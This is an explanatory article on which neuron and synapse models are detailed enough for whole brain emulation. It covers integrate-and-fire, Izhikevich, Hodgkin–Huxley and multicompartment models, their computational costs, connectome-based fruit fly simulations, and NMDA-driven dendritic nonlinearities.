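# Which neuron and synapse models are detailed enough for whole brain emulation

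## What an adequate neuron model must do, and the models to choose from

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a software model that works the way that brain worked. Nobody has yet done this for a human or any other mammal. Scanning and computing power are both obstacles, and how serious they are depends on how much of each neuron, and of each connection between neurons, the model has to contain. A modeller can represent a neuron as a single equation with a threshold or as ten thousand coupled pieces of membrane, and this choice determines what the scan must measure and what the computer must calculate.

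The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts (mV) lower than outside. Other neurons contact it at synapses, most of them on its dendrites, the branches that spread from the cell body, or soma. At a synapse, the sending neuron releases a chemical transmitter that opens channels in the receiving neuron's membrane and lets charged atoms (ions) through. Some synapses raise the receiving neuron's voltage and others hold it down. If the voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open in a chain reaction and the neuron produces a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, and triggers the release of transmitter at the axon's synapses. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and common estimates put its synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

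### Emulation and scale separation

The field's vocabulary goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. A simulation, in their usage, reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some chosen level of description. They give a formal version too. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the brain at step $t$, $I$ its input and $O$ its output, with

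$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

Here $f$ is the rule that updates the state, and $g$ is the rule that turns states into outputs. A model with its own update rule $F$ simulates the brain if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states.

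No model could reproduce a brain's activity exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the brain would grow until the two diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would still diverge from the original brain, but only as two runs of that brain from the same starting state might diverge because of noise.

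*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

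Emulating a brain "at some chosen level of description" assumes that the brain has a level that follows its own rules, so that a modeller can predict its behaviour without tracking the smaller scale underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so someone emulating an old computer can copy what its processor and memory do and ignore the currents in its transistors. Lasers also have it, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence at every level. They thought a separation might exist at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. However, they also cite experiments in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances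 do sometimes affect behaviour.

### Three standards of success

Whether a neuron model is adequate depends on what the whole emulation has to achieve. Sandberg and Bostrom list a series of success criteria, and three of them bear on the choice:

- **Criterion 3, functional brain emulation.** The model produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state.
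- **Criterion 4, species-generic emulation.** The model produces the full range of the species' behaviour and can learn as its members do.
- **Criterion 5, individual brain emulation.** The model's activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.

Very simple neurons may be enough to produce species-typical activity. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, simulated 1,000 of them on a desktop computer, each connected to all the others, and saw alpha and gamma rhythms, spindle waves and sleep oscillations. The wiring was not copied from any individual's brain, so brain-like rhythms are weak evidence that a model has enough detail for anything beyond criterion 3.

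Criterion 4 concerns change over time. An emulation with fixed synapses could not form new lasting memories and would be, in Sandberg and Bostrom's words, "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia". A neuron model that performs well for two seconds of simulated activity may also leave out processes that matter over a day. For example, lasting changes in synapses require changes in gene expression, which unfold over minutes to hours.

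Criterion 5 requires both the right equations and the right parameter values for the particular brain being emulated. The large simulations of 2008 drew their neurons' properties from preset random distributions, which might be adequate for a generic human brain but never for a particular one. Added detail makes this criterion harder to meet, unlike the others, because every extra parameter in the neuron model must be measured or inferred in the scanned brain. Fitting studies that Sandberg and Bostrom cite show that quite different sets of ion-channel strengths can produce the same activity in a model neuron. However, the sets that work lie on narrow, isolated surfaces in the space of possible values, so a slight error in one value may stop the model from reproducing that activity.

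Linssen and Koene (2025) report in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that manual checks of a reconstructed fruit fly larva brain suggested it was missing synapses. They argue that such omissions in a human emulation could erase or distort existing memories while leaving general abilities largely intact. They therefore want separate tests for the statistics of network activity, performance on standard cognitive tasks, and recall of personal memories. There is no agreed set of such tests or standard for passing them.

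### The levels and the workshop poll

John Fiala, a participant in the Oxford workshop, introduced the scale of detail that the roadmap uses. It has eleven levels, from abstract information-processing modules down to quantum interactions. Three of the middle levels concern neuron models most directly.

A level 4 model, the spiking neural network, records which neurons connect, how each one fires and what state its synapses are in, and it usually treats the neuron as a single point. Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the types and states of the membrane's ion channels, along with ion concentrations, currents, and voltages that vary across the cell. Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment. Proteins and gene expression are included only from level 7.

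Sandberg and Bostrom report that the consensus in an informal poll at the workshop "appeared to be" levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough. Two others thought that, at least until researchers understood the basics, an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, which cover the states of protein complexes and their locations in the cell. But they expected a mature emulation to run mostly on levels 4 and 5.

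Fiala thought level 4 was likely the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, while other participants put that minimum at level 5. Fiala also thought a model would probably need the complexity of level 6 or finer to fully capture what ion channels, internal chemical messengers, adapting proteins and chance failures at synapses contribute to computation.

The poll deserves modest weight. The acknowledgements name thirteen participants, including an economist and several philosophers, and no experiment at the time could answer the question. Still, the roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6 because of the poll.

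### The models

The equations below for single-point neurons follow *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (Parepko, Shulepin and Nasybullin, 2026), with slightly different notation and the capacitance restored in the first equation.

**Leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF).** The simplest spiking model in common use treats the membrane as a leaky store of charge:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g\,(V - V_0); \qquad \text{if } V \ge V_{th}, \text{ then } V \leftarrow V_{reset}.$$

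$V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $t$ is time, and $C$ is the capacitance, the charge the membrane stores per volt. $I$ is the input current, $g$ is the leak conductance, and $V_0$ is the resting voltage. When $V$ reaches the threshold $V_{th}$, the model neuron spikes and its voltage resets to $V_{reset}$.

Under a constant current the voltage heads for $V_\infty = V_0 + I/g$. If that value lies below the threshold, the neuron stays silent. If it lies above, the neuron fires at regular intervals of

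$$T = \frac{C}{g}\,\ln\frac{V_\infty - V_{reset}}{V_\infty - V_{th}}.$$

A stronger current shortens the interval between spikes, so the firing rate encodes the strength of the input. But every reset returns the neuron to exactly the same state, so it cannot fire in bursts or slow its firing under steady stimulation, as the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex do.

Izhikevich listed 20 behaviours that real neurons show when injected with simple currents. The LIF model reproduces three: it fires steadily, it fires faster for stronger input, and it adds up inputs that arrive close together. He called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations", except for proving theorems. That judgement holds only if a network needs the other 17 behaviours, which his comparison of single neurons could not establish.

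**Izhikevich's model.** Izhikevich's own proposal, from 2003, adds one variable and a squared term:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 0.04V^2 + 5V + 140 - u + I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a\,(bV - u);$$

$$\text{if } V \ge 30 \text{ mV, then } V \leftarrow c \text{ and } u \leftarrow u + d.$$

Voltage is in millivolts and time in milliseconds. The recovery variable $u$ represents the slower currents that pull the voltage back down. The parameter $a$ sets how fast $u$ changes, and $b$ sets how strongly it follows the voltage. After a spike, the voltage resets to $c$ and $u$ jumps by $d$. The 30 mV value is the peak of the spike. The spike threshold varies and is not a parameter in the equations.

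For example, take $b = 0.2$ and no input. The neuron then rests at −70 mV with $u = -14$. A sudden kick leaves $u$ no time to change, so the neuron fires if the kick carries the voltage past −55 mV. If earlier inhibition has lowered $u$ to −15, the threshold drops to about −57 mV, and an input that was too weak before can now make the neuron fire. The threshold of real neurons also shifts this way, which a model with a fixed threshold cannot reproduce.

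With suitable parameters, the model reproduces all 20 behaviours on Izhikevich's list, though never all in one cell, since some exclude others. Izhikevich was comparing his own model with its rivals, but the list comes from recordings of real cells. The model's weakness is that $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ don't correspond to anything a microscope or electrode can measure directly. A modeller can tune them to match a recorded neuron, but can't use them to predict the effect of a drug that blocks a tenth of its potassium channels, or read them from a scan of a dead brain.

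**Hodgkin–Huxley.** Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952, from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. Calculating one spike then took eight hours on a hand-cranked machine. The model derives the spike from the membrane's channels:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - \bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V - E_{Na}) - \bar g_K\,n^4\,(V - E_K) - \bar g_L\,(V - E_L),$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x(V)\,(1 - x) - \beta_x(V)\,x, \qquad x \in \{m, h, n\}.$$

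$Na$, $K$ and $L$ label the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each $\bar g$ is the conductance with every channel of that kind open, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops flowing. The gating variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1, with $m^3h$ giving the fraction of sodium channels that are open and $n^4$ the fraction of potassium channels. The functions $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_x$, fitted to measurements, give the rates at which gates open and close at each voltage.

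With these gates, the model produces spikes without a separate rule for them. A rise in voltage opens the fast $m$ gates and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more gates. Within about a millisecond, the slower $h$ gates shut off the sodium, the $n$ gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls.

Models of this kind show few behaviours with the squid's parameters, but with other parameters and more channel types they can show every behaviour on Izhikevich's list as well as the shape of the spike. Their parameters have physical meaning, which matters if an emulator has to infer them from the proteins visible in a scan. But the equations average over the random opening of single channels and treat the gates as independent of one another, which Parepko and colleagues note is untrue of real channels. The basic form also has only one voltage for the whole cell, so the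 position of a synapse makes no difference.

**Multicompartment models.** To give the neuron a shape, the modeller cuts it into pieces small enough to have nearly one voltage each, writes Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every piece, and lets current flow between neighbours:

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = I_i - I_{ion,i} + \sum_{j} g_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i).$$

Here $V_i$ and $C_i$ are the voltage and capacitance of compartment $i$, $I_i$ is the input it receives from its own synapses, and $I_{ion,i}$ is the sum of its sodium, potassium and leak currents. The last term couples compartment $i$ to each compartment $j$ that touches it, where $g_{ij}$ is the conductance of the path between them and is larger for thick, short pieces. Current flows in from neighbours at a higher voltage and out to neighbours at a lower one.

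How finely to cut follows from the way voltage fades along a cable. In a passive dendrite an imposed voltage falls off as $e^{-x/\lambda}$ with distance $x$, where

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{d}{4}\,\frac{R_M}{R_A}}.$$

In this formula $d$ is the dendrite's diameter, $R_M$ the resistance of its membrane and $R_A$ the resistance along its core. If each compartment is one-twentieth of $\lambda$ long, the voltage differs by about 5 per cent between neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom put typical values of $\lambda$ at 2 to 5 millimetres, which would allow compartments of 100 micrometres or more, but dense branching requires compartments of 10 micrometres or less. They settle on roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10⁴ per neuron.

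With active channels in each compartment, such a model can reproduce electrical events that stay within one branch, the basis of dendritic computation. Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five compartments, rather than thousands, are enough in many situations. Linssen and Koene add that error grows gradually as a modeller merges compartments, and that there is no established rule for when to stop. However many compartments the model has, its equations contain only voltages and channels. The chemistry of level 6 needs further equations for concentrations, and none of the four models specifies how a synapse turns an arriving spike into current.

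### What the models cost

Izhikevich counted the arithmetic operations needed to advance each single-point model by one millisecond. LIF takes 5, made up of four operations and a comparison with the threshold. His own model takes 13. Hodgkin–Huxley takes 120 operations per 0.1-millisecond step, or 1,200 per millisecond. Multiplying these counts by 1,000 milliseconds per second and 10¹¹ neurons gives the operations per second needed to simulate only the neurons of a human brain in real time.

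| Model | Operations per neuron per simulated millisecond | Operations per second for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LIF | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10⁴ compartments | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Zanichelli and colleagues put the speed of the American supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In theory, it could run every single-compartment model in the table faster than real time. Emulating the brain with multicompartment neurons would take about 700 such machines.

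These figures differ from the roadmap's. In their Appendix A, Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the same 10⁴ compartments per neuron, because they treat Izhikevich's operations per millisecond as operations per second. Their main estimate for level 5 is ten times too high, because they multiply operations per millisecond by 10,000 steps per second and get 10²², where 1,000 milliseconds would give 10²¹. For level 4 they list 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, but they give 10¹⁸. They estimate that a factor of ten moves the date of an affordable emulation by only about five years, so none of these errors changes the broad picture.

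The corrected level 4 figure affects the choice of model. If a computer updates every synapse at every step, the synapses require 10¹⁹ operations per second. Single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons add only about 1 per cent to that, so replacing them with LIF neurons would barely reduce the total. The reduction becomes substantial only if the program updates a synapse just when a spike arrives. At one spike per neuron per second, the synapses then require around 10¹⁶ operations per second, well below the number for the Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. With 10⁴ compartments per neuron, the compartments account for most of the computation under either update method.

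In the table, the Izhikevich model needs 92 times less computation than Hodgkin–Huxley, but this advantage is uncertain because Izhikevich counted his own model at steps of one millisecond. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, instead worked out how small the steps must be for accurate solutions when neurons fire regularly. With those steps, the two models needed about the same amount of computation, and only LIF still needed clearly less. An emulation probably needs that accuracy, since some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order in which spikes arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it prudent for this reason to assume a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds.

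Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the level of detail needed for a faithful emulation unknown, and hardware requirements "radically uncertain" as a result. They repeat the roadmap's range for a human brain, 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The report's website, *Research Report*, lists the minimum a model needs to count as an emulation: nearly all the brain's neurons, an accurate map of its synapses, a diversity of cell types, the timescale of spikes, and at least point neurons. A model that meets this minimum is a candidate, but it may still be inaccurate. The report's own hardware estimates use two examples, one with LIF neurons and one with five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. Both omit long-term plasticity, so they could not form new memories and would fail criterion 4 however good their neurons were.

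Zanichelli and colleagues regard which details a model needs as a strictly empirical question. They propose to settle it in roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can collect wiring, molecular data and activity recordings from the same individual. Fly models built on a measured wiring diagram are an early step. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a similar test, in which researchers would build the most detailed model possible of a small system and then remove detail until the model's behaviour noticeably changed.

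## The case for simple neurons joined by a measured wiring diagram

Some researchers think that a brain's wiring mostly determines what it computes. They accept that ion channels, dendrites and internal chemistry affect how each neuron responds, but they expect these effects to average out over many inputs, or to be regular enough that a modeller can capture them with a few fitted numbers, such as a neuron's threshold and the strength of each connection. On this view, point neurons are detailed enough for an emulation, provided that the modeller has an accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses) and knows which connections excite and which inhibit.

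*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's slogan for the idea, "I am my connectome". The fruit fly's internal compass is a good example of wiring that seems to explain function. It is a physical ring of neurons, and the connections between them move a patch of activity around the ring as the fly turns.

### Large networks without measured wiring

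Simple neurons made very large simulations possible before anyone had a suitable wiring diagram. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2007 simulation by Frye and colleagues of 8 million Izhikevich neurons with 6,300 synapses each, which ran only ten times slower than real time on 4,096 processors. Two years earlier, Izhikevich had simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly the numbers in a human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors that took 50 days to simulate one second of activity.

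Izhikevich's program avoided storing 10¹⁵ connections by generating them again each time it needed them. An emulation can't do this, because the connections of a particular brain don't follow a formula and have to be stored. Sandberg and Bostrom add that modellers of the time chose the size of a network to suit their computer, and that none of the models used scanned data. One network in their survey had 22 million neurons with six compartments each, so it was both larger and more detailed than Frye's. No brain had the same wiring as these networks, so nobody could check whether they behaved like a brain wired the same way.

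### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Fruit flies offered a better test. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) joined 20,089 spiking neurons with about a million synapses, but software had predicted those connections from images of neurons. Researchers later traced a connectome from electron-microscope images of a fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) to simulate 127,400 LIF neurons with about 50 million synaptic connections.

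Every neuron in the model has the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, which the team took from earlier fly research. With slightly simplified notation, the voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ obeys

$$T\frac{dv_i}{dt} = s_i - (v_i - V_0), \qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -\frac{s_i}{\tau}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the combined drive from the neuron's synapses, $V_0$ is the resting voltage of −52 mV, $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron $j$ spikes, $s_i$ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

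$$w_{ji} = \pm\, 0.275 \text{ mV} \times n_{ji},$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$. The sign depends on the transmitter that software predicts neuron $j$ releases. The 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter, and it is the same for every synapse in the brain.

In these equations, a single spike raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most 16 per cent of the jump in $s_i$, and the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds after the jump. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so one spike can make the next neuron fire only if the two cells share at least about 160 synapses. Otherwise several spikes have to arrive close together.

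Most of the tests concern feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 10 to 200 spikes per second and recorded MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. MN9 fired, and did so faster on the side opposite the stimulated neurons, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food. The team then shuffled the connection strengths while keeping their overall distribution. MN9 fired in every run with the real strengths and in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

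They also compared the model with living flies, using earlier experiments and new ones in which light switched chosen neurons on or off. Some of the results were:

| What the model had to predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Whether cell types known to respond to sugar would respond | 10 of 10 |
| Whether activating each of those types would trigger MN9 | 8 of 10 |
| Which types were necessary for feeding on sugar, among those known to be | 3 of 5 |
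| Whether activating a cell type would extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Neurons whose silencing would reduce the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Neurons whose silencing would make no difference to it | 4 of 5 |

Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. The screen of 106 cell types raises that average, because only 14 of them made flies extend the proboscis and a rule that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 per cent. The model scored 95 per cent on the screen and found 10 of the 14. Without the screen, 84 per cent of its predictions agreed with experiment.

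Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments confirmed both results. Activating the neurons reduced flies' response to a weak sugar solution but did not stop them from responding to one twenty times as concentrated.

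The model also did well on a separate circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one by 103 synapses and the other by 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and imaging in live flies showed the same result. The direct connections alone might not reveal this difference, because in the model three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal.

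This is strong evidence that wiring and simple neurons can explain which cells take part in some short pathways from sensation to movement. It is weaker evidence about how those cells fire. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they warned that it may reproduce precise timing poorly. They mostly tested whether a neuron or a movement switched on, and quite different neuron models might give the same results. The shuffling experiment showed that connection strengths matter, but it did not test whether more realistic neurons would do better.

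The model's failures suggest what it lacks. All its neurons are silent unless something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. That probably explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. A modeller could fix this by adding background activity, without giving up point neurons. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides. These signalling molecules can act well beyond the synapse, and the model doesn't include them. Shiu and colleagues also cite recordings from the roundworm *C. elegans* in which anatomical connections alone predicted the spread of activity poorly, apparently because signals also travelled outside synapses.

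A further problem for whole brain emulation is that the connectome came from one fly and the experiments used others. Flies have very similar brains, so the comparison can still test whether the model reproduces species-typical behaviour. But it provides no evidence that the model retained anything the scanned fly had learned, and the model cannot learn anything new because its synapses are fixed. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in flies, whereas learning drives much of it in the mammalian cortex. The same method may therefore work less well in a human brain than its success in the fly suggests.

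### Giving the model a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, presented a version of the fly model with a simulated body. According to Eon's announcement, quoted in Human Progress's *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, this version combines the 2024 brain model, a physical simulation of a fly called NeuroMechFly v2, and other research on how the brain coordinates body parts. Eon also said the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the result of the 106-type screen, while accuracy across all the tests was 91 per cent.

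Giving the model a body makes new tests possible, because the model's movements can change what it senses next. But the 2024 connectome leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries the brain's commands to the legs and wings. Something outside that wiring diagram therefore had to turn the brain's output into coordinated steps. Realistic walking in such a simulation may come as much from the body's controller as from the simulated brain.

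A newer map fills this gap. On 3 September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The Janelia research campus, Google and partners made the map, which has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord. Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games and controlling robots.

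Mineault looked into these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those with available source code did not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. One fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it had been overtrained on a single track and did not generalise to others. It also made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own weights until the fly performed the task. With enough training, a network with quite different wiring might learn the same task, so success is weak evidence that the fly's particular wiring matters. Comparing the results with those from shuffled wiring, trained in the same way, would help to separate the effect of the wiring from that of the training.

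Even a complete connectome omits much of what a simulation needs. Mineault lists the current that each synapse passes, its exact strength and delay, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers have to guess these values, take them from other studies or fit them. The 2024 model used crude guesses for most of them and still made good predictions, which is a reasonable defense of simple neurons for feeding and grooming. However, a full sensorimotor loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

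### How well a weighted sum predicts a neuron

Evidence of a different kind comes from recordings of living neurons. In a study published in *Nature Physics* in May 2026, Christopher Lynn asked how much of a neuron's activity a model could explain if each input contributed independently. Lynn divided recordings into short windows and marked each neuron as active or silent in each window. The model gives the probability that a neuron is active ($y = 1$) as

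$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}.$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 if input neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is silent, $w_i$ is that input's weight, and $b$ sets the neuron's baseline activity. This logistic unit, a standard artificial neuron, is even simpler than LIF because its output depends only on its current inputs.

For the median neuron in the mouse hippocampus, such units explained over 90 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the neuron would be active. In *C. elegans* the figure was 62 per cent. Lynn told Scientific Frontline, in *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026), that he had expected these direct effects, the effects of particular input combinations and the effects of unobserved influences to account for roughly equal shares.

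The result suggests that simple neuron models can predict activity, but it is doubtful evidence that they capture the mechanism behind it. Lynn's "inputs" were recorded neurons whose activity helped predict that of the output neuron, and nobody knew whether they had synapses onto it. Two neurons may be active together because a third drives both. The prediction also used activity from the same time window as the output. A running emulation has to calculate each moment from its own previous state, so a small error can affect everything that follows.

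*Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (Safaai and Sabatini, 2026) shows how a weighted sum can succeed even when inputs interact. Suppose a neuron tends to fire when exactly one of two inputs is active, but not when both are. No weighted sum can represent this rule. But if the two inputs are almost never active together, the data contain few examples of their interaction, and the neuron appears to respond to each input separately. In a simulation with four such pairs, when both members of a pair were active only 0.5 per cent of the time, the weighted-sum model captured 91 per cent of the information that the inputs could provide. It captured almost none when all combinations were equally common.

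Correlated inputs add to the problem. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of windows in which input $i$ is active, and let $\delta_i = x_i - p_i$. The product $\delta_i\delta_j$ represents an interaction between two inputs, and its overlap with input $i$ alone is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\delta_i\delta_j, \delta_i) = (1-2p_i)\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j).$$

If an input is active half the time, the overlap is zero. But the median neuron in the hippocampal recording was active in only 1.3 per cent of windows, so $1-2p_i$ was about 0.97. When two such inputs are correlated, a model without interactions can absorb part of their interaction into its ordinary weights.

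To see whether this mattered in real data, Safaai and Sabatini selected 776 sets of one output and three inputs from the same hippocampal recording. In 674 of them, a weighted sum explained at least half of the information available from the inputs. Safaai and Sabatini then kept each neuron's measured responses but counted all eight combinations of inputs equally. In 324 of the 674 sets, the weighted sum now explained less than half. When they repeated the procedure on 13,480 artificial sets with no interactions, none dropped below half.

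They had chosen sets in which the problem was likely to appear, so these numbers don't show that half of hippocampal neurons combine inputs in complicated ways. A milder reweighting, which removed the correlations but kept each input's activity rate, lowered the median share explained only from 75 to 68 per cent. Results in the visual cortex were also more stable. And the sets consisted of recorded neurons that weren't known to be synaptic partners, so an unrecorded cell could have caused an apparent interaction.

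Someone who favours simple neurons might fairly object to weighting all input combinations equally, on the grounds that an emulation needs to be accurate only for the inputs a brain actually receives. But rare combinations may matter for a new experience or an unusual memory, and an emulation that runs for years will encounter many of them. Recordings of ordinary activity cannot settle whether they matter. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar point about fitting models in general, and call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off.

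### One circuit at several levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a more direct test, which is to remove detail from a "gold standard" model of a circuit until its behaviour changes. The simpler model would need to reproduce the properties that matter for the circuit's computation, but not every voltage. If it did, that would be evidence of scale separation in that circuit. However, the comparison cannot show that a process is unnecessary if the gold standard model lacks that process too.

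In 2020, Billeh and colleagues built two versions of a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons and the same connections. One version had spatially extended neurons at its core, and the other used point neurons throughout. After tuning, the two had similar distributions of firing rates, which supports using point neurons to study average activity. But the dendrites in the detailed version were passive, so neither version could produce the local electrical events that are a major reason to model dendrites in detail.

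Rössert and colleagues simplified a richer reference model, the Blue Brain Project's detailed reconstruction of a small piece of rat cortex. Their software moved each synapse to the soma and filtered its current to imitate the effect of travelling along a dendrite. It then fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to each detailed cell. The simplified network agreed well with the original in most tests, though disturbances died out slightly faster. This is probably the best example of using fitted parameters to capture the effects of cellular detail. However, the software fitted those parameters around one level of network activity, and a brain's activity would not stay near that level as it slept, woke and concentrated.

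In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) added detail to an established LIF model of a patch of cortex by replacing its neurons with single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley ones and adjusting several parameters. The new network reproduced the old one's resting firing rates and the way a brief input spread through its layers. Because parameters were adjusted, this shows only that either neuron model can produce those averages, not that the individual neurons behave alike.

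Their work also weakens the practical argument for LIF. By Izhikevich's count, Hodgkin–Huxley neurons need 240 times as many operations as LIF neurons, but in machine-learning tasks, Hodgkin–Huxley networks took only about 1.6 times as long to train as LIF networks. The difference was this small partly because the Hodgkin–Huxley networks used a less precise method of solving the equations, which might not be accurate enough for an emulation.

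Chen and colleagues did find a difference when they tried to imitate a single cell. They started with a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large excitatory cell of the cortex, receiving spikes through 639 synapses. They trained two substitutes on its voltage and spikes, one with a LIF soma and one with a Hodgkin–Huxley soma. The Hodgkin–Huxley version matched the voltage more closely under all four kinds of stimulation they tried, and it generally reproduced more of the spikes, with more accurate timing. The practical difference is somewhat smaller than the voltage errors suggest, since most other neurons receive only the spikes. Still, the result suggests that the way a soma generates spikes is hard to capture by adjusting a LIF neuron's parameters. Both substitutes added up their weighted inputs before the soma, so neither could represent an interaction between neighbouring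 synapses on the same dendrite.

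## The case for modelling dendrites

Sandberg and Bostrom doubted in 2008 that a model could ignore where synapses sit on a neuron. They thought dendrites might well perform a significant function that no point neuron can reproduce. If so, an emulation would have to simulate at least some parts of each neuron separately.

They also reported a more moderate view from a 2006 review by Herz and colleagues, who judged that models with a few compartments could carry out most of the computations known to matter biologically. The possible exception was some forms of nonlinear processing in dendrites, where a branch's response is not proportional to its input. Most of the argument since then has been about how much that exception matters.

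### How nearby synapses strengthen each other

The best-known nonlinearity comes from the NMDA receptor. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release the transmitter glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of channel in the receiving dendrite, AMPA receptors and NMDA receptors. AMPA receptors open almost at once and pass current at any voltage. NMDA receptors pass little current at the resting voltage because magnesium ions block most of their pores.

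If several neighbouring synapses are active at once, their AMPA current raises the local voltage, which drives some of the magnesium out of the NMDA receptors' pores. The receptors then pass more current, which raises the voltage further and clears more pores. With enough active synapses, the process sustains itself and the branch produces an NMDA spike. According to *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways*, these local spikes last 50 to 100 milliseconds, up to a hundred times as long as a spike at the soma.

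Modellers often describe the magnesium plug with a formula that Jahr and Stevens fitted to recordings in 1990. At a typical magnesium concentration, the current into the dendrite is

$$I_{NMDA} = \bar g\,s\,B(V)\,(E - V), \qquad B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28\,e^{-0.062V}}.$$

Here $\bar g$ is the largest possible conductance, $s$ is the fraction of receptors that glutamate has activated, and $E$ is about 0 mV. $B(V)$ is the fraction of pores free of magnesium, with $V$ in millivolts. It rises from about 4 per cent at −70 mV to 23 per cent at −40 mV. Over the same range, the current through an AMPA receptor falls by 43 per cent because the voltage gets closer to $E$, while the current through an NMDA receptor triples.

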